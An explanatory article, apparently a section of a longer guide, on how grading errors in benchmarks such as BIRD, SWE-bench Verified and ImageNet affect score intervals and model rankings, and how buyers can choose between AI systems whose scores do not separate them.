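Even a paired test would assume that all nine models were evaluated under the same conditions. The scores come from Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, and Chandrahas points out that the table doesn't show whether Meta ran its competitors' models itself or copied their published results. Differences in prompts or scoring could easily account for a gap of 0.8 points.

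## Whether an interval can account for grading errors

All the margins so far assume that the grader is right. The checklist's interval for BIRD is meant to allow for wrong grades too. BIRD's top entry, CHASE-SQL with Gemini, passed 74.9% of 1,534 tasks, and a check of about 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. To estimate the true success rate from these two numbers, an analyst has to assume how wrong reference queries affect the grades. Depending on the assumption, the estimate is 69.1%, 82.5% or 84.8%.

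### The checklist's formula

Zhu and colleagues adjust each score as follows, where e is the share of wrong reference queries:

true rate = e + (1 − 2e) × observed rate

For the top entry this gives

0.1165 + 0.767 × 0.749 ≈ 0.691

They then calculate the standard error as if 69.1% were the score. It is 1.18 points, so the 95% interval runs from 66.8% to 71.4% and excludes the 74.9% that the grader reported.

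The formula assumes that a pass and a fail are equally likely to be a grading error, though the only assumption the paper mentions is normality. The entry passed 1,149 tasks and failed 385. The formula counts 11.65% of the passes (134) as wrong and 11.65% of the fails (45) as right, which gives 1,060 right results, or 69.1%.

This can't be true of every system on the leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent that does nothing scores 0% on BIRD, yet their formula gives it a true rate of 11.65%. The weakest entry, T5-Base, rises from 6.3% to 16.5%. For the adjusted figures for T5-Base and the top entry to both be right, the grader would have to reject 66% of T5-Base's correct answers but only 4% of the top entry's. There is no obvious reason why wrong reference queries would cause such a large difference.

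### Starting from the true result

It makes more sense to define error rates from the true result. The false-fail rate is the share of right results that the grader fails, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong results that it passes. The observed rate is then

observed rate = (1 − false-fail rate) × true rate + false-pass rate × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

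Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen formula, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to benchmarks graded by a language model.

Suppose BIRD's grader flips right and wrong results equally often, so that both rates are 11.65%. The top entry's true rate is then

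(0.749 − 0.1165) / 0.767 ≈ 0.825

The score's standard error, 1.11 points, also has to be divided by 0.767, which gives an interval of 79.6% to 85.3%. When right and wrong answers are misgraded at the same rate, the checklist's formula converts a true rate into an observed one, in this case 82.5% into 74.9%. Applying it to the observed 74.9% distorts the score a second time.

The assumption that the grader fails right answers as often as it passes wrong ones can't be right at the bottom of the table, where it gives T5-Base a true rate of −7.0%. If the grader passed 11.65% of wrong answers, a system that got every answer wrong would still score about 11.65%, but T5-Base scored only 6.3%.

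A third possibility is that a faulty reference query fails every answer. The false-pass rate is then zero, and if the faulty tasks are as hard as the rest, the top entry's true rate is 0.749 / 0.8835, or 84.8%, with an interval from 82.3% to 87.2%. This possibility is closer to how BIRD works, since a wrong reference query usually returns the wrong rows and a right answer won't match them. But it would mean no one could score above 88.35%, and Zhu and colleagues report a score of 92.96% for a human SQL expert. If the expert's tasks had as many faulty queries, some answers must have passed despite them.

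| | Published score | Checklist's formula | Equal flips | Faulty queries fail everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL expert | 93.0% | 83.0% | 106.0% | 105.2% |
| CHASE-SQL + Gemini | 74.9% | 69.1% | 82.5% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4 | 46.4% | 47.2% | 45.3% | 52.5% |
| T5-Base | 6.3% | 16.5% | −7.0% | 7.1% |
| Agent that does nothing | 0% | 11.7% | −15.2% | 0% |

If wrong reference queries are the main source of error, the top entry's true rate is probably above 74.9%, and the checklist moved the score in the wrong direction. The 11.65% figure isn't enough to show whether they are the main source, because it measures wrong reference queries, not wrong grades. A wrong answer can also pass against a correct reference query if both happen to return the same rows.

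The intervals above are also calculated as if 11.65% were exact. It is an estimate from 500 tasks, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points, and including that margin widens the last interval from 82.3–87.2% to about 81.1–88.4%.

### Equal and unequal grading error

Someone who only wants to know which system is better may not need any of this. If the false-pass and false-fail rates are the same for every system, then

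observed lead = (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate) × true lead

The correction divides every lead by the same number. As long as the grader is more likely to pass a right result than a wrong one, that number is positive and the systems stay in the same order.

The strength of the evidence doesn't change either, because the correction divides the lead and its standard error by the same number. In the earlier example, system A leads system B by 3 points with a standard error of 1.73. Correcting for equal flips at BIRD's rate gives a lead of 3.9 points with a standard error of 2.26. If faulty tasks instead fail every answer, the corrected lead is 3.4 points with a standard error of 1.96. The lead is about 1.7 standard errors in all three cases.

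The checklist's intervals don't have this property. The formula shrinks every lead by 23%, but the standard error is calculated from the adjusted score and doesn't shrink. BIRD's first-place entry leads the seventh by 4.0 points, which is significant because the unpaired margin is 3.1. After the adjustment, the lead is 3.1 points and the margin is 3.3. The arithmetic removed the evidence against chance, which is one reason the revised leaderboard's rank ranges are so wide.

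Epidemiologists call equal error non-differential misclassification and unequal error differential misclassification. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* explains that non-differential misclassification tends to make an effect look smaller than it is, with some exceptions. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same shrinkage in clinical trials that misclassify which patients responded to a treatment.

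The same rate of grading errors can lower two systems' scores by different amounts. A 10% false-fail rate takes nine points from a system that is right 90% of the time and six from one that is right 60% of the time. The better system loses more points, but never enough to score below the other.

It can fall behind if the rates differ. What matters is each system's net grading error, which is its false passes minus its false fails:

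true lead = observed lead − (A's net error − B's net error)

Suppose the grader wrongly fails 20 of A's results and 41 of B's, and makes no other errors. Correcting these errors turns A's observed lead of 15 tasks into a lead of six for B.

### How much the worst case could change

An analyst who doesn't know whether the errors are equal can still work out the most they could change the score. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, gives the bound for yes-or-no survey answers. If at most a share e of the answers are wrong, the true rate is within e of the observed rate. For BIRD's top entry, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 87%.

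The paper also gives a narrower range under a stronger assumption. If the grader misgrades at most 11.65% of right answers and at most 11.65% of wrong ones, the true rate lies between 71.6% and 84.8%. The checklist's 69.1% falls outside this range because it would require the grader to pass 28% of the top entry's wrong answers.

The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski had derived both results in 1995. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that they distinguished errors unrelated to the true results from errors that may depend on them. The bounds here hold for both kinds of error, so they apply even if a grader errs mostly on hard tasks or unusual solutions.

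The bound doubles for the difference between two systems' scores, because the errors could raise one score by e and lower the other by e. **If nobody knows which tasks are faulty, a lead is certain to remain after any regrading only if it exceeds 2e.** On BIRD, 2e is 23.3 points, so the top entry is certain to stay ahead of only the 11 lowest of the other 60 entries, even before allowing for chance.

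A three-point lead is safe only if fewer than 1.5% of the tasks are faulty. A alone passed 45 of the 500 tasks, and B alone passed 30. If eight of A's 45 had wrong answer keys, and correcting the keys gave each of those tasks to B instead, B would lead 38 to 37.

A published list of the faulty tasks makes the bound much tighter. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) sets out Horowitz and Manski's bounds for a clinical trial in which some patients' outcomes are known to be unusable. Applied to two systems on the same tasks, they give

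true lead = lead on the sound tasks, as a share of all tasks, ± e

because the most that can happen on the faulty tasks is that one system solves them all and the other solves none. **If the faulty tasks are known, the lead on the sound ones has to exceed only e.**

Suppose auditors identify ten faulty tasks out of 500, or 2%, and A leads B by 14 tasks on the other 490. That lead is 2.8% of all 500 tasks, more than the 2% that are faulty, so A would still be ahead by four tasks even if B solved all ten faulty tasks and A solved none. If the auditors had reported only how many tasks were faulty, the threshold would have been four percentage points, and A's three-point lead would have fallen short.

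These limits describe the worst case, in which every error hurts the same system. That is unlikely unless something about that system causes the errors. If each of eight corrections were equally likely to help A or B, all eight would help B only once in 256 times. But if a few per cent of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, this method can't rule out that correcting them would reverse a small lead, so a buyer who wants more certainty needs to look at the errors themselves.

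### Regrading a random sample

The direct way to do that is to grade a random sample of each system's results by hand, passes as well as fails.

Suppose a person checks the automatic grades on a random 100 of A's results and finds two false passes and seven false fails. These errors lowered A's score by about five points, so the corrected score is 76% + 5%, or 81%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this correction, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference. The correction needs no assumption about how the errors arise, and it is right on average over many random samples.

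The sample adds chance error of its own. Nine of the 100 results were misgraded and the net error was five, so the standard error of the correction is

√((0.09 − 0.05²) / 100) ≈ 3.0 points

If the 100 hand-graded tasks are separate from the 500 behind the score, as in Chen and colleagues' analysis, the combined standard error is

√(1.9² + 3.0²) ≈ 3.5 points

and the interval for A runs from about 74% to 88%. That is almost twice as wide as the ordinary interval, but it now allows for grading error.

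The same counts give the error rates for the Rogan–Gladen formula. The grader failed seven of the 81 results that were actually right (8.6%) and passed two of the 19 that were actually wrong (10.5%). The formula again gives 81%. But the false-pass rate is based on only 19 results, so one more false pass would raise it to 16%.

A grader can be wrong often and still have a small net error, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI grader checked whether recommended products existed in a shop's catalogue. It made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the measured rate by only four points. A small net error for one system doesn't guarantee that the errors will cancel for another.

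Estimating one system's lead over another requires correcting both scores. If B's results have as many grading errors as A's, and the errors are unrelated, the difference between the two net errors, estimated from 100 hand-graded tasks, has a standard error of 4.2 points. Reducing that to one point would take about 1,750 tasks, more than three times as many as the benchmark has.

A buyer with only two candidates can use the regrading effort better. A and B got different grades on 75 tasks, so a person can regrade all of those and then a random sample of the other 425. Two good systems usually have the same true result on a task, so an error that affects only one of them usually shows up as a difference in their grades. The person should not see the automatic grade first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a labelling form that displayed the AI grader's verdict, and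 lists this as a weakness of its check.

### Correcting the scores of AI graders

Most recent work on these corrections concerns language models used as graders when no program can check the answer. Lee and colleagues simulated an AI grader that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Such a grader overstates the score of any system that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the score of any better one. With 1,000 tasks, the ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the system's true rate of right answers unless that rate was near 75%. An interval based on the Rogan–Gladen formula and 200 hand-graded answers contained it about 95% of the time.

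The corrected intervals can be too wide to be much use. On data from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and human votes for a tenth of the comparisons, they contained the true win rate in at least 95% of trials for each of six models, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. Lee and colleagues tried seven AI graders on this data, and none was accurate enough for its corrected scores to beat a simple average of the human votes. By their formula, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers has to be right more than 85% of the time to have any chance of beating that average.

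The formula becomes unreliable when its denominator, one minus the sum of the two error rates, is small. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) used a grader that gave a denominator of about 0.44, so any error in the estimated rates more than doubled in the result. With very few hand labels, the formula can produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three examples of one kind of answer for one catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an alternative based on constrained maximum likelihood.

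Researchers disagree about which correction to use. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference gives narrower intervals in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it still works when the hand-graded answers are easier or harder than the benchmark's, if the grader's error rates stay the same. If they do, a tester could also measure the rates once and reuse them for every new system, which would save a lot of hand grading.

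For comparing systems, this saving is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI graders mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. In biology, both graders were much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's:

| Gemma's lead in biology | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
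|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The uncorrected grades put the wrong model ahead, and applying the same correction to both models made that false lead about two or three times as large. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. A shared correction only multiplies the lead, so it can't restore the right order when unequal grading errors have reversed it. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals were about 100 points wide. Only prediction-powered inference, with a separate hand-graded sample for each model, put the models in the right order, but it made Gemma's lead about three times too large.

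Biology was an extreme case because the graders could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The graders did better in mathematics, and their error rates for the two models were not clearly different. Even so, the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 5.7 or 8.9 points. Fiedler recommends that anyone who compares models with an AI grader report its error rates for each model separately, with intervals, and make weaker claims when the rates differ. The practical course for a buyer is to hand-grade a random sample of each candidate's own results. Lee and colleagues' objection to prediction-powered inference then does not apply, because the sample and the score come from the same kind of tasks.

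## Whether grading errors change which system comes first

Researchers have corrected benchmarks and ranked the systems again to find out whether unequal grading errors reverse the order of systems on real leaderboards. A different system came first on the corrected tasks from BIRD, the text-to-SQL benchmark, but the order hardly changed on SWE-bench Verified or on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

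### The BIRD correction

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) first audited 498 tasks from Mini-Dev. BIRD's makers had picked these from the Dev set, the 1,534 public tasks used for the scores on the checklist's revised leaderboard. For each task, an AI agent running OpenAI's o3 ran queries on the database and reported possible faults. SQL experts checked every reported fault, then looked for similar mistakes in other tasks on the same database. They found faults in 263 of the 498 tasks (52.8%).

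In 152 of these, the annotators had misunderstood the database. One task is to find what percentage of a certain kind of trading card is available in French. The reference query counts a card once for every language it appears in, which gives 13%. Counting each card once gives 48%, but a system that did so was wrongly marked as failing.

Other faults are more debatable. Several tasks about patients' ages give the formula for age as the current year minus the year of birth. The auditors marked this formula wrong because it ignores birthdays, but a system that used it had still done what the task asked. The 52.8% therefore reflects a strict standard.

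For the second part of the study, Jin and Zhu drew 100 tasks at random from the whole Dev set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query in 41 tasks, the question in 19, the background information in 17 and the contents of the database in six. They then ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions. These are seven of the 16, with ranks in brackets:

| Agent | Original tasks | Only reference queries corrected | Everything corrected |
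|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 69% (13) | 71% (7) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 71% (7) | 69% (11) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 75% (3) | 68% (13) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 75% (3) | 81% (1) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 80% (1) | 81% (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 70% (10) | 75% (5) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 58% (15) | 52% (16) |

After all the corrections, CHESS rose from seventh place to a tie for first with GenaSQL. MAC-SQL climbed nine places, while GSR and OpenSearch-SQL each fell nine.

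Some of these changes in rank reflect small differences in score. Eight agents finished between 68% and 71%, so GSR, in 13th place, was only three points below seventh, and its score had gone up. The change at the top was larger. Contextual-SQL led CHESS by 11 points on the original tasks and trailed it by 10 on the corrected ones. By Wang's rule for estimating the standard error of a lead, the margin of error for two such agents on 100 tasks is about nine points. A buyer who checked whether the original lead could be due to chance would have found it significant and picked the agent that did worse on the corrected tasks.

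Jin and Zhu measure how much the overall ranking changed with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 tasks was 0.32. With only 16 agents, that figure is imprecise (the 95% interval is about −0.2 to 0.7). The ranking on the original 100 tasks had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full Dev set, so the sample was fairly representative, and correcting its tasks changed the order more than sampling did.

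### Why some agents gained and others lost

The corrections raised the agents' scores by about eight points on average, but the changes ranged from a gain of 19 points for CHESS to a loss of four for SFT CodeS and another agent, DTS-SQL. The order would have stayed the same if every agent had gained eight points.

CHESS went from fail to pass on 26 of the corrected tasks. In 12 of them, Jin and Zhu had changed only the reference query. In 11 of those 12, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one, so the benchmark had marked a correct answer wrong. The annotators' most common mistake, in five of the 12, was forgetting to count each item only once, as in the trading-card task.

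SFT CodeS had benefited from the same mistakes. On two tasks, it made the same counting error as the annotators and passed, then failed once the reference query was fixed. CHESS failed both tasks before the fix and passed them afterward. The lists of changed results show nine tasks in all on which the correction turned a fail into a pass for CHESS and a pass into a fail for SFT CodeS. Each of these tasks shifted the gap by two points in CHESS's favor, so together they account for 18 of the 23 points by which CHESS's lead grew.

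An agent may repeat the annotators' mistakes because it learned from examples that contain them. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* describes an audit that found wrong reference queries in 52.1% of about 2,500 tasks from BIRD's training set. Training a model on a cleaned version instead of the original improved its accuracy by 16% on corrected test tasks. SFT CodeS and DTS-SQL, which lost the most ground, are small models fine-tuned to write SQL. If their makers used BIRD's training set, the models would have learned the annotators' mistakes too. This can't be the whole explanation, because Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL also lost ground, and neither was fine-tuned.

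One of the corrections affected the agents much more evenly, so it left their order almost unchanged. In some tasks, a wrong query passed because the database contained nothing that would expose the error, so Jin and Zhu added rows that did. This changed the agents' scores by between −3 points and +1, and the rankings with and without the added rows had a correlation of 0.95.

### How far to trust the corrected order

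The full correction changed the questions and the data as well as the answers, so part of the change in ranking could come from agents responding differently to clearer questions. The version in which people corrected only the reference queries separates the two effects. CHESS scored 80% on it, a gain of 18 points compared with 19 under the full correction, and Contextual-SQL fell to 13th. The rank correlation with the original order, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.4. Errors in the reference queries were therefore enough to change which system came first. CHESS was first or tied for first under all four kinds of correction that Jin and Zhu tried.

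The rankings below first place are less certain. GSR came third when only the reference queries changed and 13th when everything did. Rerunning an agent also changes its score somewhat by chance. On the corrected tasks, CHESS gained 26 passes and lost four, a net gain of 22, but its score rose by only 19, so it must have lost a net three more on tasks that nobody had corrected.

The correction could also favor the way OpenAI's models write SQL, because the auditing agent ran on one of those models and Jin and Zhu revised each task for up to three rounds to reach agreement with it. The ten agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 11 points on average, compared with three for the other six. But the gap was about as large when people had repaired the reference queries to fit the questions as written, so a more likely reason is that GPT-4o had learned less from BIRD's own examples.

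A buyer shouldn't treat the corrected ranking as a lasting one, because a newer comparison reversed the order of two systems. In the January 2026 study, GenaSQL beat OpenSearch-SQL by 12 points on the corrected tasks, with both running on GPT-4o. Thinking Machines later reported scores on the corrected Mini-Dev with both running on GPT-5.2, and OpenSearch-SQL was the strongest of the five open-source agents tested, ahead of GenaSQL. The newer model may suit OpenSearch-SQL better, or the 100 tasks in the January study may have favored GenaSQL.

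*Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (2024), an earlier paper by another group, also reports a change in the ranking of systems on BIRD. On corrected queries, simple prompts without examples outperformed more elaborate methods.

### A test of the checklist's interval

The correction also puts CHESS above the interval that Zhu and colleagues recommend consulting. Their revised leaderboard lists CHESS with a published score of 65.0%, an interval of 59.1% to 63.9% and a possible rank of 7 to 37. The corrected score was 81%. It is based on only 100 tasks, but its Wilson interval of 72% to 87% is still entirely above theirs.

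The intervals are also an unreliable guide to the ranking. The interval for Contextual-SQL, 65.7% to 70.4%, is entirely above the one for CHESS, so a user who followed the checklist would have concluded that Contextual-SQL was clearly better.

CHESS is an imperfect test case because Jin and Zhu ran it with GPT-4o in one chosen configuration, which may not be the system behind the 65.0% entry. GenaSQL also ran with substitute models. RSL-SQL avoids this problem because its leaderboard entry also names GPT-4o. Its interval from the checklist is 60.8% to 65.6%, and it scored 76% after correction, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 83%. Ten of the 16 agents, including these three, appear on both lists without an obvious change of model generation. Eight of their corrected scores are above the checklist's intervals, one is below and one is inside.

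A better estimate of the fault rate would not have rescued the formula. Jin and Zhu corrected the reference query in 41% of their sample. Putting 41% into the checklist's formula in place of 11.65% gives CHESS

0.41 + 0.18 × 0.65 ≈ 0.527

or 52.7%, which is even further from 81%.

RSL-SQL, OmniSQL and DTS-SQL all scored 60% on the original 100 tasks, but after the corrections they scored 76%, 69% and 56% respectively. A formula that uses only an agent's score and one fault rate for the whole benchmark could not have predicted these results, because it would give all three agents the same adjusted score.

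The checklist's 11.65% comes from an audit by Arcwise, but Jin and Zhu cite the same audit for a fault rate of 32.3%. Neither paper explains the difference. The most likely reason is that the figures count different things. The 11.65% covers only wrong reference queries, which affect 58 of the 498 Mini-Dev tasks, while the 32.3% covers the 161 tasks with any fault, including an ambiguous question or wrong background information. The checklist's example describes the tasks as a random sample, but Jin and Zhu report that BIRD's makers chose them carefully, so neither rate necessarily holds for the full Dev set.

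### SWE-bench Verified with stronger tests

The checklist's introduction cites another reanalysis, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were incorrect. *UTBoost* looked for wrong fixes that had passed.

They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task and ran them on both the agent's code and the original developers' fix. When the two behaved differently, two researchers examined the tests and the code to decide whether the original tests were too weak. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. They also repaired the program that reads the test results, which had recorded some tests under the wrong names in more than half of the 500 tasks. Altogether, they found 169 wrong fixes that had counted as passes.

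The 24% figure means that 11 of the 45 agents changed rank. But none moved more than two places, and every change was between agents that had started within 0.8 points of each other. The top two were Amazon Q Developer at 55.0% and devlo at 54.2%. Correcting the grading errors removed seven passes from Amazon Q Developer and three from devlo, which left them tied at 53.6%. On 500 tasks, a lead of 0.8 points is far too small to rule out chance, so a buyer who looked at the interval for the lead would already have treated their order as undecided.

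The ranking stayed the same because the errors were few and spread fairly evenly across agents. The 169 wrong passes average fewer than four per agent, or about 0.75 points. Correcting them lowered scores by between 0 and 1.6 points, whereas on BIRD the effect of the corrections differed by up to 23 points between agents.

This doesn't prove that the SWE-bench Verified ranking was right. Yu and colleagues could find only false passes, and only on tasks that at least one agent had passed. OpenAI's later audit found many tests that reject correct fixes, which might affect agents less evenly than false passes do. The scores also date from December 2024, when the best agent passed 55% of the tasks. Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang worked on the checklist, the BIRD correction and this reanalysis, so this study isn't independent of the other two.

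### Evidence from image classifiers

The best-known evidence that rankings stay the same despite grading errors comes from programs that categorize images. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. When they removed the mislabelled images, the ranking of 34 models did not change.

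On the mislabelled images alone, the order nearly reversed. NASNet-large, which had agreed most often with the wrong labels, fell from first to 29th when graded against corrected labels. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, because a model that matched a wrong label can't match the corrected one. But the reversal also shows that the larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes better than the smaller ones had, as SFT CodeS apparently did on BIRD.

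The two studies fit together once the share of faulty tasks is taken into account. If f is that share, then

corrected lead = (1 − f) × lead on sound tasks + f × lead on corrected tasks

Suppose A leads B by five points on the sound tasks but trails by 20 on the faulty ones once their grading is corrected. If 3% of the tasks are faulty, A still leads by 4.25 points overall. If 20% are faulty, the two are level, and if 50% are, B leads by 7.5 points. Errors that affect only a few per cent of tasks rarely change the order, even when they affect the two systems very differently, unless the lead is small. About half of BIRD's tasks had faults, which could easily decide the order.

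Northcutt and colleagues calculated that, on ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by six percentage points.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, gives the most developed defence of rankings in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He argues that the order of models on a benchmark is more reliable than their scores. One piece of evidence is *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different, with noisy labels taken from web text. When the researchers trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracy usually drops sharply when a dataset changes.

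In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) consider how to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers using a fixed number of imperfect labels. They prove that collecting one label each for more items works better than collecting several labels for each item and taking the majority.

The reason is that random label errors, like other equal grading errors, only shrink a lead, while extra items reduce the chance error. If a single label is wrong 10% of the time, the observed lead is 80% of the true one. A majority of three labels is wrong only 2.8% of the time and preserves 94% of the lead. But single labels cover three times as many items, which divides the standard error by √3. Measured in standard errors, the lead is larger by a factor of

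0.80 × √3 / 0.944 ≈ 1.47

The checklist cites this paper as a source for its items on statistical significance and on interpreting flawed results. The proof requires label errors to be unrelated to which classifier is right, and BIRD doesn't meet that condition. When the annotators and one of the agents make the same counting mistake, adding more tasks from the same annotators only makes the wrong order look more certain.

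### Whether this carries over to language models

ImageNot's models all trained on the same new data before the researchers compared them. Language models come with different training, which may or may not have included tasks like those in the benchmark. Hardt's own group finds that these differences make language model rankings much less stable. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. The models, tested as released, often ranked differently even on benchmarks meant to measure similar skills. The rankings agreed far better after every model was given the same extra training for each benchmark.

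This supports Hardt's view of rankings, but only for comparing what models could do after equal preparation. That comparison is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data. Most buyers use a model as released, and the same study gives them reason not to rely on the order from a single benchmark.

There is some evidence from BIRD, however, that grading errors may have little effect on rankings. BIRD-SQL (2025), the team behind the benchmark, reviewed every Dev task and released a corrected set in November 2025. It published the scores of 16 language models on this set and on BIRD's hidden test set, prompting them all the same way. Gemini 3 Pro came first on both and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second, and the rank correlation between the two sets, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.93. The notice mentions corrections only to the Dev set, so the hidden set may still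 have faults like the old ones, but if it does, they barely affected the order of these models.

The models' scores on the revised Dev set ranged widely, from 37% to 69%, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Rankings in the middle of the table were less consistent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was third on the hidden set but seventh on the revised one. Still, the contrast with the 16 agents is large. Agents have their own examples, fine-tuning and methods of choosing an answer, so they have more ways to differ in how far they share the annotators' habits than general-purpose models given the same prompt.

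## How to choose when the scores do not separate the candidates

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place on Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark from Snorkel AI (2026), with 34.7% each, so a buyer couldn't choose between them by that score. Many practitioners think that even without a tie, buyers should use public scores only to make a shortlist, then choose from it based on their own tasks, prices and risks.

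Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) argues that SWE-bench scores can rule out weak coding models but may not identify the best one for a particular company. A model that scores 30% probably isn't ready for production, and one that scores 90% probably has the raw ability. But the benchmark's tasks come from popular open-source projects, while a company's developers use private libraries that the model wasn't trained on and follow house rules that the benchmark doesn't test. A model with 88% may therefore serve them better than one with 92%. Microsoft advises running both models on the same everyday tasks and comparing the results and costs.

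Some practitioners already work this way. The 19 people interviewed for *More than Marketing?* used low scores to rule systems out more often than high scores to approve them. One called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark. Speech recognition developers were happier with their benchmarks because they count wrongly transcribed words, which is close to what their users care about.

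### Whether benchmark leads carry over to real work

In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared SWE-bench Verified scores with the judgment of four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without being told where each came from. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a score of 100% means that the model's fixes were approved as often as the human fixes.

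Across five models, the approval rate averaged 34.9 points below the success rate on the benchmark's tests before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23% of the results, or 33% after the adjustment.

If every model lost the same share, a buyer could still rely on the order. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it:

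| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first either way, but GPT-5 fell from second place to a tie for last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. Code quality matters much more to a company that will maintain the code for years than to someone who needs a script to work once.

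The horizons are rough estimates, because most SWE-bench tasks are short and METR had to extrapolate. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the fix after the maintainer's comments. METR also counted every result that failed the tests as unacceptable. It found only one valid fix among the rejected results for 27 tasks, but OpenAI's audit suggests that wrongly rejected fixes may be more common.

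The gap may be wider on bigger tasks. In an earlier study, METR (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks whose human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The model passed the tests on 38% of them. METR's staff checked 15 of the model's results by hand, and none was ready to merge.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including research plans, data analysis and graphics. People grade each result against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees in the November 2026 round. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's staff work, 17 points below Claude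 Fable 5.2.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the predecessors of those two models had both scored 65% a month earlier. That round had only 11 tasks, according to Stewart. With so few tasks, a 17-point gap is significant only if the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences is below about 25 points. The November gap therefore gives a buyer with similar work good reason to test both models, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general.

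Combining many benchmarks into one number can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 when only software engineering benchmarks counted. A software company could have used the software engineering scores to narrow its shortlist before running any trial.

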